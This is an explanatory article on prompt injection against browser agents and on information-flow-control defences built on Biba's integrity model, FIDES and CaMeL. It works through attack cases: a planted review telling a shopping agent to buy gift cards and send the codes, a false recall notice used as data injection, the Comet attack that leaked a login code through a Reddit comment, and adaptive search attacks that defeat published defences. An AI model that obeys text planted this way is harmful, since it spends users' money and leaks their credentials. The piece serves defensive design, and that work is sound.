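# Information-flow control and Biba-style integrity labels for browser agents

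## How text on a web page can redirect a browser agent

A browser agent is a language model, together with the code around it, that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are commercial examples. A user might ask one to book a flight, and the agent then visits the relevant sites, usually in a browser where the user is already logged in. Because the agent also reads text that strangers have written on those sites, a sentence planted in a review or an advertisement can change what it does with the user's accounts.

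Information-flow control is one family of defences against text that redirects an agent. Designers label the parts of a page by who wrote them or how much trust they deserve. Ordinary code, rather than the model, tracks those labels as the agent works and decides which content may influence which action. The idea goes back to Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. Such a system is complex to build, and the case for it depends on how browser agents work and how well simpler defences have worked.

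### The loop, the page and the actions

A browser agent runs in a loop. At each step, the harness (the ordinary code around the model) gives the model the user's request, a description of the current page, and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action. The harness checks the action, carries it out in the browser, and starts again with the resulting page.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, formalize this. At step $t$ the model works from a context $c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$, where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is outside data such as page content, $k$ is fixed background knowledge and $h_t$ is the history. The model assigns probabilities to the possible actions, the agent takes the most probable one, $a_t$, and the context changes to $c_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(c_t, a_t)$. Someone who can post a review controls only part of $d_t$. But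 what the model reads or writes at one step can enter the history for the next, so a review read at step 3 may still affect a click at step 9 on a different site.

The model receives a reduced form of the page. When a browser loads a page, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree in which every heading, button, link and stretch of text is a node. The full tree of a modern page is very long, so many agents instead read an accessibility snapshot, a text summary that lists the page's elements with an identifier for each. Others use screenshots, or both snapshots and screenshots.

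Take a shop page as a running example. The user has asked for a good kettle under $40, and the snapshot looks roughly like this:

```
[11] heading  "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres"
[12] text     "$34.00"
[13] button   "Add to basket"
[21] text     "Review by T.: Boils quickly, handle stays cool. ..."
[30] link     "Sponsored: copper kettle, today only"
[41] text     "Pay with saved card ending 4417"
[42] button   "Place order"
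```

The shop's developers wrote the buttons, a customer wrote the review, an advertiser wrote the sponsored link, and the saved card belongs to the user. The snapshot doesn't record who wrote or owns each item. The word "Sponsored" appears only because someone chose to include it in the link's text.

The model can reply with only a few generic actions, such as clicking element 13, typing words into a box, or going to an address. The effect of a click depends entirely on the page. Clicking element 13 is easy to undo, but clicking element 42 spends money, so it is a consequential action, meaning one that uses the authority of the user's account. Named tools, such as a function that sends an email, make it much easier for an agent's harness to determine what an action will do.

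### Orders and facts in the same stream

Now suppose that T. is an attacker who uses the rest of the review to instruct shopping agents to buy gift cards and send T. the codes before finishing. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a page rather than from the user.

The model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the review as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Training can make it give more weight to some parts of that sequence than to others, but this learned tendency doesn't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the review. Language models have no equivalent of the prepared statement, which solved a similar problem in databases. With a prepared statement, the programmer fixes the command first and passes the visitor's input separately, so the input can't turn into a command.

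It would be hard to separate instructions from data in page text, because the text is supposed to influence the agent. If the agent is shopping for a kettle, for example, the prices on the page should affect its choice. Honest pages also contain many instructions, such as to enter a postcode or tick a box before continuing, and an agent that ignored them couldn't complete its task. So the wording of a sentence doesn't determine whether the agent should act on it.

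An attacker can also redirect an agent without giving it commands. Patlan and colleagues list three goals an attacker might have: adding an unauthorised task to the user's, replacing the user's task with an unauthorised one, or corrupting the reasoning or data used in the user's own task. The first two are instruction injection, in which the attacker plants text instructing the model to do something the user did not ask for. The third is data injection, in which the attacker plants false data that leads the model to a wrong choice within the user's task. In the shop, T. might write that the maker has recalled the steel kettle and that the copper one replaces it. The agent would then buy the wrong kettle while still carrying out the user's task, and a filter that looks for commands would find none.

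The two can blend. Patlan and colleagues planted steps in the stored plans of web agents and found that steps posing as natural follow-ups to the user's request worked better than unrelated ones. For example, the planted steps might lead an agent from a recipe search to nearby restaurants, then to the user's home address, then to sending that address away. Requests for opinions were by far the easiest to corrupt, with attacks succeeding 94.7% of the time. That figure doesn't carry over to web pages, because the attacks went in through the agent's memory, which a reviewer can't normally reach. The pattern is still a worry for shopping, where much of the work is forming an opinion about products.

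Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible carrier of planted text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 14,719 pages modelled on the traffic of a working browser agent. Some of the attacks are in hidden elements and HTML comments. Others appear in visible paragraphs that a language model rewrote so that the attack suited the page's subject. The benchmark also includes harmless passages that resemble attacks, so that a detector cannot rely on surface cues. The most capable models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still made mistakes on these pages.

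### The Comet case

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, published a working attack on Comet, described in Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. The planted text was in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. Without further action from the user, the agent read the email address on the user's Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was signed in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account.

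Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed. After publication on 20 August, Brave found that the flaw remained and reported it again.

In an October follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib extended the finding to other products and showed that text people cannot see in an image can still steer an agent that reads screenshots. They called the problem systemic. Willison (2025), a programmer who has long written about these attacks, noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether the vendors had fixed the new bugs. These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often criminals use them.

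The same-origin policy is the first of two standard web protections that did nothing here. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, and the policy stops a script from one origin reading another origin's pages, so a script on Reddit cannot read Gmail. In the Comet attack, the agent opened Gmail with the user's login, as the user would have, and carried the code back to Reddit in its context, without any script trying to read across origins. Chaikin and Sahib judge the policy "effectively useless" in this situation, along with the related rules for sharing data between origins. Designers can set new origin limits for the agent itself, but browsers did not come with any. On the shop page the policy is also too coarse to help, since the review and the "Place order" button come from the same origin.

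The second protection is script filtering. Careful sites strip executable code from what users submit, so that a review can't run a program in the next visitor's browser. T.'s review is plain English with no code in it, so it passes through the filter.

### How far training and filters get

Because the rest of the web doesn't separate instructions from data, developers have put a lot of work into trying to teach models to do so. They usually measure progress by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. What the rate means depends on how that goal is defined. In one study, success means a purchase or a leaked file, while in another it means getting the model to print a fixed phrase.

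An attack's success rate depends even more on who is attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods fitted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the fitted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. In their search attack, a language model proposes variants of a planted text, the system scores each variant by how close it comes to the goal, and the best ones are used to generate the next round.

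Training a model to ignore injected instructions did not protect it any better than the other defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, but 96% under the search attack. Two prompt-based defences, one that marks off untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it, went from attack success rates as low as 1% to above 95%. This is consistent with Patlan and colleagues' earlier finding that a similar wrapper was good enough against naive attacks. The search attack also got past three of the four separate detector models more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's step as a prerequisite for the user's own task, or as company policy, with no obvious call to disobey.

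Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. In a direct comparison on a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers because the test conditions differed. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and all 12 defences depended on some model reacting correctly to hostile text.

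Newer models are far more resistant. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. In a February 2026 test on graphical interfaces, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

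The same document reports results by type of work. The safeguards are classifiers that inspect incoming text. In the browser test, they also inspect outgoing actions, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
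| Browser (10 attempts per scenario) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Desktop interface (200 attempts) | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, stronger attacker (200 attempts) | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The table gives the attack success rate both per attempt and per scenario, and the two can differ widely. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attack would have worked at least once in about 23% of the scenarios. It did so in only 9%, because the successes were concentrated in a few pages where the attack worked repeatedly.

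Zero out of 110 is an impressive result, and the 2025 numbers are out of date, but this doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Red-teamers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the newer ones, so the test lacks the adaptive search that defeated earlier defences. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. The stronger coding attacker, trained on the scenarios in the test, still broke 36 of 40 with safeguards on.

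Most of the remaining failures came from older models, which answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a request triggers Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content. They account for 21 of the 29 browser failures and all of the coding failures in the harder test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of those coding requests directly, and no attack on them succeeded. This is good evidence that the new model resists attacks, but weaker evidence that the product does, because users also get answers from the older models. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported.

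These tests measure only how often a model follows an injected instruction. A model with a low score could still be misled by data injection, such as a review with a false recall notice, which contains no instruction.

### Designing for the worst case

Even an attack that rarely works can hijack many sessions, because every agent that opens the page reads the same text. If T. posts a review that hijacks 1% of the agents that read it, ten thousand visits would give T. about a hundred hijacked sessions. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught. That seems right for an agent inside one company, but it is less reassuring for a consumer browser, which an attacker can install at home and test attacks on in private. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully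 solved, according to The Decoder.

Many designers therefore assume that once a model has read attacker text, it may output anything the attacker wants, rather than asking how likely it is to resist. Chaikin and Sahib conclude from the Comet case that once a model has received both the user's request and page content, the browser must treat its output as potentially unsafe. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues for the same starting point from the history of software. It compares trying to build an always harmless model to trying to write an always harmless program, and argues that decades of practice suggest starting with a realistic account of the attacker instead. Zhang and colleagues describe CaMeL, one of the best-known designs of this kind, as a layer meant to keep the system secure even if the underlying model is compromised.

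This assumption is a rule for design, not a prediction. Most agents that read T.'s review will probably ignore it. But a design that follows the rule has to treat any click on "Place order" after the agent reads the review as one T. might have chosen. The user's safety then depends on what the harness lets through, and the harness is ordinary code that people can inspect and test.

Taken literally, the assumption would also make the agent useless, because shopping requires reading pages that other people wrote. A harness that refuses every click has an attack success rate of 0% but can't complete a purchase. Studies of these defences therefore also report the task completion rate, which is the share of benign tasks the agent finishes correctly.

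## Biba's 1977 integrity model applied to an agent's context

A useful harness needs a rule that allows some clicks and refuses others. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described several such rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The US Air Force was sponsoring work at MITRE on a secure version of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer. Earlier work had dealt with who may read a secret. Biba asked how to stop people and programs from corrupting information that others depend on.

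### Subjects, objects and levels

Biba divides a system into subjects, which are active parts such as running programs, and objects, which are passive containers of information such as files. Every subject or object $x$ has an integrity level $il(x)$. An object's level reflects how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. A subject's level depends on how much the system's owners trust its user and how much authority its task needs.

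A subject can observe an object, modify an object, or invoke another subject, which means asking it to do something. Running a program counts as observing it, because the subject reads its instructions from the object. This fits language models well, since a model has no separate channel for instructions.

Biba illustrates the difference between direct and indirect sabotage with violence between people. Stabbing someone is direct, while poisoning their food is indirect. Planting text in a review is like poisoning the food, because T. can't access the user's account, but the agent can, and it reads what T. wrote.

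Bell and La Padula, also at MITRE, had already written rules for secrecy. If $sl(x)$ is the security level of $x$, their rules are roughly:

$$s \text{ observes } o \Rightarrow sl(o) \le sl(s)$$
$$s \text{ modifies } o \Rightarrow sl(s) \le sl(o)$$

The reading rule stops people with a low clearance from reading top-secret files. The writing rule, or star-property, stops a program handling secrets from copying them into a file that anyone can read. In Rushby's more exact version (*The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, 1986), the star-property applies only to subjects that the system does not already trust.

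Integrity levels have to be separate from security levels. Biba's example is a database of interstate roads that the military would need in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it, and no single level gives both results. The shop page has the same problem because it contains T.'s review, which is public but untrustworthy, and a saved card number that is reliable and private. A harness therefore needs an integrity label for how far a piece of content can influence actions and a separate confidentiality label for who may receive it.

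### Three policies

Biba's strict integrity policy turns the secrecy rules upside down and adds a limit on invocation:

$$s \text{ observes } o \Rightarrow il(s) \le il(o)$$
$$s \text{ modifies } o \Rightarrow il(o) \le il(s)$$
$$s_1 \text{ invokes } s_2 \Rightarrow il(s_2) \le il(s_1)$$

A subject can't read data of lower integrity, write to data of higher integrity, or invoke a subject of higher integrity. Without the invocation rule, a low-integrity program could get around the writing rule by invoking a high-integrity program to make the change.

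Biba proves that under these rules information never moves from a lower level to a higher one. If each subject $s_i$ in a chain reads object $o_i$ and then writes to object $o_{i+1}$, the reading and writing rules require $il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i) \le il(o_i)$ at every link, so the last object can't have a higher level than the first.

The low-water-mark policy lets a subject read anything, but the subject's level falls to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

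$$il'(s) = \min\{il(s),\, il(o)\}$$

The writing and invocation rules still apply, using the subject's current level, and the same guarantee about chains holds. Biba adapted the idea from an earlier time-sharing system, ADEPT-50, which raised a program's secrecy level as it opened more sensitive files.

The ring policy also lets a subject read anything, but the subject's level stays fixed. It keeps only the rules on writing and invocation. These rules block direct sabotage, but the subject has to guard against indirect sabotage by checking whatever it reads. Biba wanted to use program verification to establish that the subject does this checking.

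### The policies on the shop page

Suppose there are two levels, with Untrusted below Trusted. The subject is the agent, meaning the model and its context. It starts at Trusted because it has read only the user's request. The title, price and buttons are Trusted because the shop's developers wrote them, and the review is Untrusted. The user's account at the shop is a Trusted object, and clicking "Place order" modifies it.

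| Policy | May the agent read the review? | Agent's level afterwards | May it then place an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Trusted | Yes, without having seen the review |
| Low-water-mark | Yes | Untrusted | No |
| Ring | Yes | Trusted | Yes, including an order that T. prompted |

Under the strict policy, the harness has to leave the review out of the snapshot. The agent can still buy the steel kettle based on its name and price, but the user asked for a good kettle, and most of the evidence of quality is in the reviews. Under low-water-mark, the agent can read every review and pick the best kettle, but then it can't make the purchase. An honest review has the same effect as an attack because the rule depends on who wrote the text, not on its content.

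The ring policy lets the agent do the shopping, but it also lets the attack succeed. If T. persuades the agent to order gift cards, the harness allows the order because a Trusted subject is modifying a Trusted object. An agent whose only protection is its model's training is in effect running the ring policy. The model is supposed to check what it reads, but nobody can verify a language model the way Biba hoped to verify programs.

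The invocation rule matters once an agent has helpers. After reading the review, a low-water-mark agent can't ask a Trusted payment program to place the order for it. A Trusted agent can hand the review to an Untrusted helper, such as a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools. But Biba points out that if a call returns an answer, each side must have the right to invoke the other, so both must be at the same level. The helper's summary therefore can't simply come back as Trusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a related rule that a parent agent can give a sub-agent only its own policy or a stricter one.

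All of this assumes the harness can label individual parts of the page. Biba notes that a mechanism that controls access only to whole files can't enforce a rule about part of a file. If a harness can label only whole pages and marks the shop page Untrusted, a low-water-mark agent can no longer place an order once it reads the page. If the harness marks the page Trusted because it came from the shop's address, all three policies let T. through. Biba's proofs assume the levels are correct, and in the Air Force someone had the job of assigning them. Nobody does this for the web, so a browser defence such as Prismata, which builds on Biba's model, has to work out the labels itself.

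### Combining labels

Real systems need more than two levels, and they need a rule for labelling anything that draws on several sources. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides one. The flow relation $A \to B$ means that information in class $A$ may move to class $B$. Anything computed from both classes belongs to their join, $A \sqcup B$.

Denning derives the properties of these operations from what programs can do. If $A \to B$ and $B \to C$, then $A \to C$ must also hold, because a program could copy the information in two steps. A result computed from $A$ and $B$ must be subject to the restrictions on both, and to no others. If the set of classes is finite, these properties make it a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a unique least upper bound.

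For integrity, trusted information may flow into untrusted places (Trusted → Untrusted), so the join of the two labels is Untrusted. Biba orders the labels the other way, with Trusted at the top, so Biba's minimum is the same operation as Denning's join.

Labels can also be sets. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses subsets of {U, S}, where U means untrusted, S means secret, and the join is the union. On the shop page, the review carries {U}, the card details carry {S}, and a context containing both carries {U, S}. Comet's context was also {U, S} when Comet posted the user's login code to Reddit. A harness tracking these labels could have refused the post because of the S alone.

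Denning also distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies data, from implicit ones. If `b` starts at a nonzero value and a program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`, anyone who later looks at `b` can tell whether `a` was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Much of what a browser agent does involves implicit flows. A click on element 42 contains no words from the review, but the review may be the reason for the click. A harness that searched the agent's actions for copied review text would miss that influence.

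Inaction can also carry information, which causes trouble when one session acts on what another left behind. Suppose the basket's label changes to match whatever goes into it. A morning session reads the reviews and adds the steel kettle unless a review warns against it. An evening session, with a fresh context, orders whatever is in the basket, or the copper kettle if the basket is empty. T.'s false recall notice leads the morning session to add nothing, so the basket keeps its Trusted label and the evening session buys the copper kettle. Denning describes the same flaw in systems of the 1970s. One remedy is to update the label of every object that a process could have changed, whether or not it did.

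### Why the context has one label

In an ordinary program, a compiler can determine that `total = price + shipping` doesn't depend on the review. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, because any earlier token may affect any later output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an open research problem.

Until someone solves it, a harness that wants a guarantee has to assume that everything in the context influenced the next action. It therefore gives the context a single label, the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far. If $\ell(x_i)$ is the label of the $i$-th item, then

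$$L_t = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_t), \qquad L_{t+1} = L_t \sqcup \ell(x_{t+1}).$$

Garby and colleagues label conversations in this way. For integrity, the rule is Biba's low-water-mark policy with the agent as the subject.

A join can leave a label unchanged or make it more restrictive, but never relax it. Over a long task the label therefore tends to drift towards the most restrictive value, a problem known as label creep. In the kettle task, the sponsored link alone would make the context Untrusted, even if the agent never opened it. Everything the model wrote from then on would be Untrusted too, including its notes to itself. Replacing the context with the model's own summary doesn't help, because the summary came from an Untrusted context.

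Starting again does help. LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language for agents, has one command that clears the conversation and another that forks it, so the agent can do a side task in a temporary copy. The main conversation never contains the review that the copy read. But the copy's answer keeps its label, even when the program shows that answer to the main conversation.

Biba saw the same problem in 1977 and wrote that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can sabotage its own work just by reading something, and can recover only by restarting. Biba also considered a version in which objects lose integrity whenever a lower-level subject writes to them. Carelessly written programs would then lower everything to the lowest level in the system. That version makes the corruption visible but doesn't prevent it.

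### Noninterference and its exceptions

The rules so far specify which accesses to block. Purdue University's lecture slides *Topic 18* note that the Bell and La Padula model never defines what it means for no illegal flow to occur. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition, called noninterference, in 1982. In the version given by the research institute SRI, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other later receives.

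To apply this to the shop, imagine running the agent twice with the same request and the same page, except that T. writes review $r$ in one run and review $r'$ in the other. Models choose their words partly at random, so the test has to compare probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{orders} \mid r] = \Pr[\text{orders} \mid r'] \quad \text{for all } r, r'.$$

If this holds, T. can't affect what the agent buys, however clever the review is. Garby and colleagues proved a theorem of this type for every program in LLMbda, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof by computer. Their guarantee doesn't cover whether a program finishes, so T. might still be able to stop a purchase.

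Full noninterference is too strict for a shopping agent. The user wants honest reviews to affect the purchase, but noninterference blocks their influence along with the attack. Practical systems therefore allow exceptions, which designers try to keep few and easy to inspect.

Endorsement makes an exception to the integrity rules by deliberately treating a particular piece of untrusted data as more trustworthy. For example, the harness could reduce T.'s review to a star rating, check that it is a whole number from 1 to 5, and endorse the number. That number can't contain an instruction about gift cards, but T. can still give a bad kettle five stars, so this blocks instruction injection but only limits data injection. An approval request, in which the harness pauses and asks the user to allow an action that the policy would otherwise block, works as an endorsement by a person. It is only as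 reliable as the user's review of the request. In LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing data weakens only the integrity guarantee and leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

Declassification is the equivalent for secrets. The shop needs the user's delivery address, so the harness has to release it at some point. A declassification is robust if untrusted data can't influence whether the release happens or what it contains, so that an attacker who can plant text learns no more than one who can only watch. If the harness fills in the saved address when the user asked to buy something from this shop, T. can't influence the release, and it is robust. It isn't robust if the harness lets the model select what to send after the model has read T.'s review. In the Comet attack, a stranger's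 comment determined both what the agent released and where it went.

Exceptions like these date from about the same time as the rules. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) exempted trustworthy subjects from the star-property, but only if someone had demonstrated that they wouldn't cause the leaks it was meant to prevent. No one can currently demonstrate this for a language model, which is a good reason to give the power to endorse or declassify to a short piece of harness code or to the user, rather than to the model that reads the pages.

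### Too rigid for ordinary work

Biba recommended the strict policy for Multics because it gave the greatest practicable protection and was simple enough to understand and verify. But Biba conceded that some users would find it "too cumbersome for practical use", which has been the standard complaint about the model ever since. Most useful work involves using information from less trusted sources. The complaint also applies to agents. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports that turning on confidentiality and integrity checks reduced the task completion rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because of the integrity checks.

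Biba's own answer was to relax the policy in stages. An organisation that finds the strict policy too restrictive can use the ring policy. If that is still too restrictive, it can fall back on security levels and let subjects modify only objects at their own level. As a last resort, it can use low-water-mark as an audit tool, which records how far each object may have been corrupted but blocks nothing. In the shop example, the log would show that the agent had read a stranger's review before it bought the gift cards, which might help with a refund but wouldn't stop T. from getting the codes.

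Business software took a different approach, the Clark-Wilson model, which Ivan (1991) lists alongside Biba's in a survey of integrity models. It lets users change important records only through certified procedures, such as one that posts both sides of an accounting entry. A certified procedure may accept untrusted input if it either turns the input into a valid record or rejects it, which amounts to endorsement built into the program. A harness could do something similar by replacing the unrestricted click on "Place order" with a checkout procedure that accepts only one kettle, a total of at most $40 and the user's saved address. T. could then influence which kettle the agent buys, but couldn't add gift cards to the order.

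Other approaches keep Biba's rules but change what they apply to. Designers can split an agent into several subjects, so that one part reads reviews and another places orders. They can also use finer labels, so that one untrusted sentence doesn't taint a whole page. Neither approach helps with mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. Biba acknowledged that integrity levels do little against accidents, and an agent that misreads $340.00 as $34.00 on a fully Trusted page would satisfy all three policies.

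## FIDES and CaMeL: labels for agents that call named tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes splitting an agent so that the part that reads untrusted text can't act on it. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A separate quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them and serves as the harness.

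Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner has the harness fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and then run the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`. The harness passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the result as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner has the harness show `$VAR2` to the user. The planner handles only variable names, so an instruction in the email never reaches it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but the only harm it can do is write a bad summary.

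Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the planner only when the model sorts text into fixed categories and the harness checks that the answer is one of them. He still called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a hijacked summary to trick the user, for example into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

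Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a different weakness, which *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the planner sends the document there without seeing the address. The plan is what the user asked for, but an attacker supplied one of its arguments. FIDES and CaMeL both address this by labelling the variables.

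### How FIDES labels and hides data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, built at Microsoft. In one example, the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting.

The tool that reads email returns structured data, with a label on the whole result or on each field. The integrity label is Trusted or Untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, so $\{A,B,C\}$ and $\{B,C,D\}$ combine to $\{B,C\}$.

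The harness also keeps a context label. If it showed the emails to the planner, the context would become Untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy, and the agent could no longer use the calendar. FIDES therefore compares each field's label $\ell$ with the context label $L$. If $\ell \not\sqsubseteq L$, showing the field would make the context label more restrictive, so the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It shows the planner all other fields directly. The planner might see when each email arrived but not the email's text, and the context stays Trusted.

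The planner can pass a variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Opening it gives the context the variable's label. Here the planner needs to determine only whether anyone has requested a meeting, so it has the quarantined model return either true or false. The harness enforces this with constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format.

FIDES can record the answer's type in its label. The types form an order by how much information they can carry:

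$$\text{true/false} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

The answer is labeled Untrusted, but it carries only one bit, and a designer can write a policy that accepts it. The planner reads the answer, finds that there is a request, and has the quarantined model put the details in another variable. The planner then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

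Before each tool call, the harness checks a policy. Let $\ell_f$ be the label of the decision to call tool $f$, and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ the labels of its arguments. The strict policy for a consequential action requires that

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{Trusted}.$$

A separate confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is in the set of people who may read it.

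Designers can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments. For a messaging tool, they might require a Trusted recipient but allow Untrusted text in the message. The address for Bob's document came from the notes, so it is Untrusted and the harness would stop the call. The calendar task needs a looser policy, because the decision and the event details depend on the emails. An attacker could therefore add a false meeting to the calendar, but couldn't make the agent forward the user's mailbox.

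FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that its tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which concerns the direct copying of data. Explicit secrecy requires that the exact steps the agent followed in one run have the same effect on public data from any two starting states that differ only in their secrets. It doesn't cover implicit flows, such as a message that the agent sends only when a private email mentions a merger. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking these flows would rule out too many tool calls. Garby and colleagues object that leaving them unblocked makes the system hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether a value that got through was an intended exception or a leak.

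### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In 2025 Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it, mainly with GPT-4o, and compared it with a basic agent that shows the model everything. Their attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives task completion rates without attacks and the number of injections that succeeded in separate attack runs.

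| Agent (GPT-4o, 2025) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks for both agents. Hiding data in variables let FIDES complete about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, FIDES did worse than the basic agent because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. The checks also had little effect on the basic agent there, since the policies allow many travel tools in an Untrusted context. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

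The policy causes many of the remaining failures by design. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on data that the agent finds during the task, compared with 10% or less in the other two environments.

The zeros in the table depend partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a field Untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. Nobody has a list of such places for the web. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful but their policies allowed, and attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its tool calls, which would include some kinds of data injection. They did not test constrained outputs, so the results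 don't show how well those work.

One banking task shows how much depends on the labels. The user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but not their amounts, which were labeled Trusted. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious, and the harness allowed it to change the password. The amounts were labeled Trusted only because no AgentDojo attack uses them, but in a real account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

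### CaMeL: a program written from the request

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, goes further in separating planning from reading. Its planner writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes   = get_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
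file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program in a restricted version of Python. Willison explains that the interpreter gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Since `address` comes from `notes`, it carries the tags of `notes`. The policy for `send_email` might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the address fails that test, the harness can ask the user for approval.

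The planner never sees the notes, so no text in them can add a line to the program. But this design also rules out requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines which tools to call. FIDES can attempt such a request by opening the list, but the harness then blocks consequential calls or asks the user about them.

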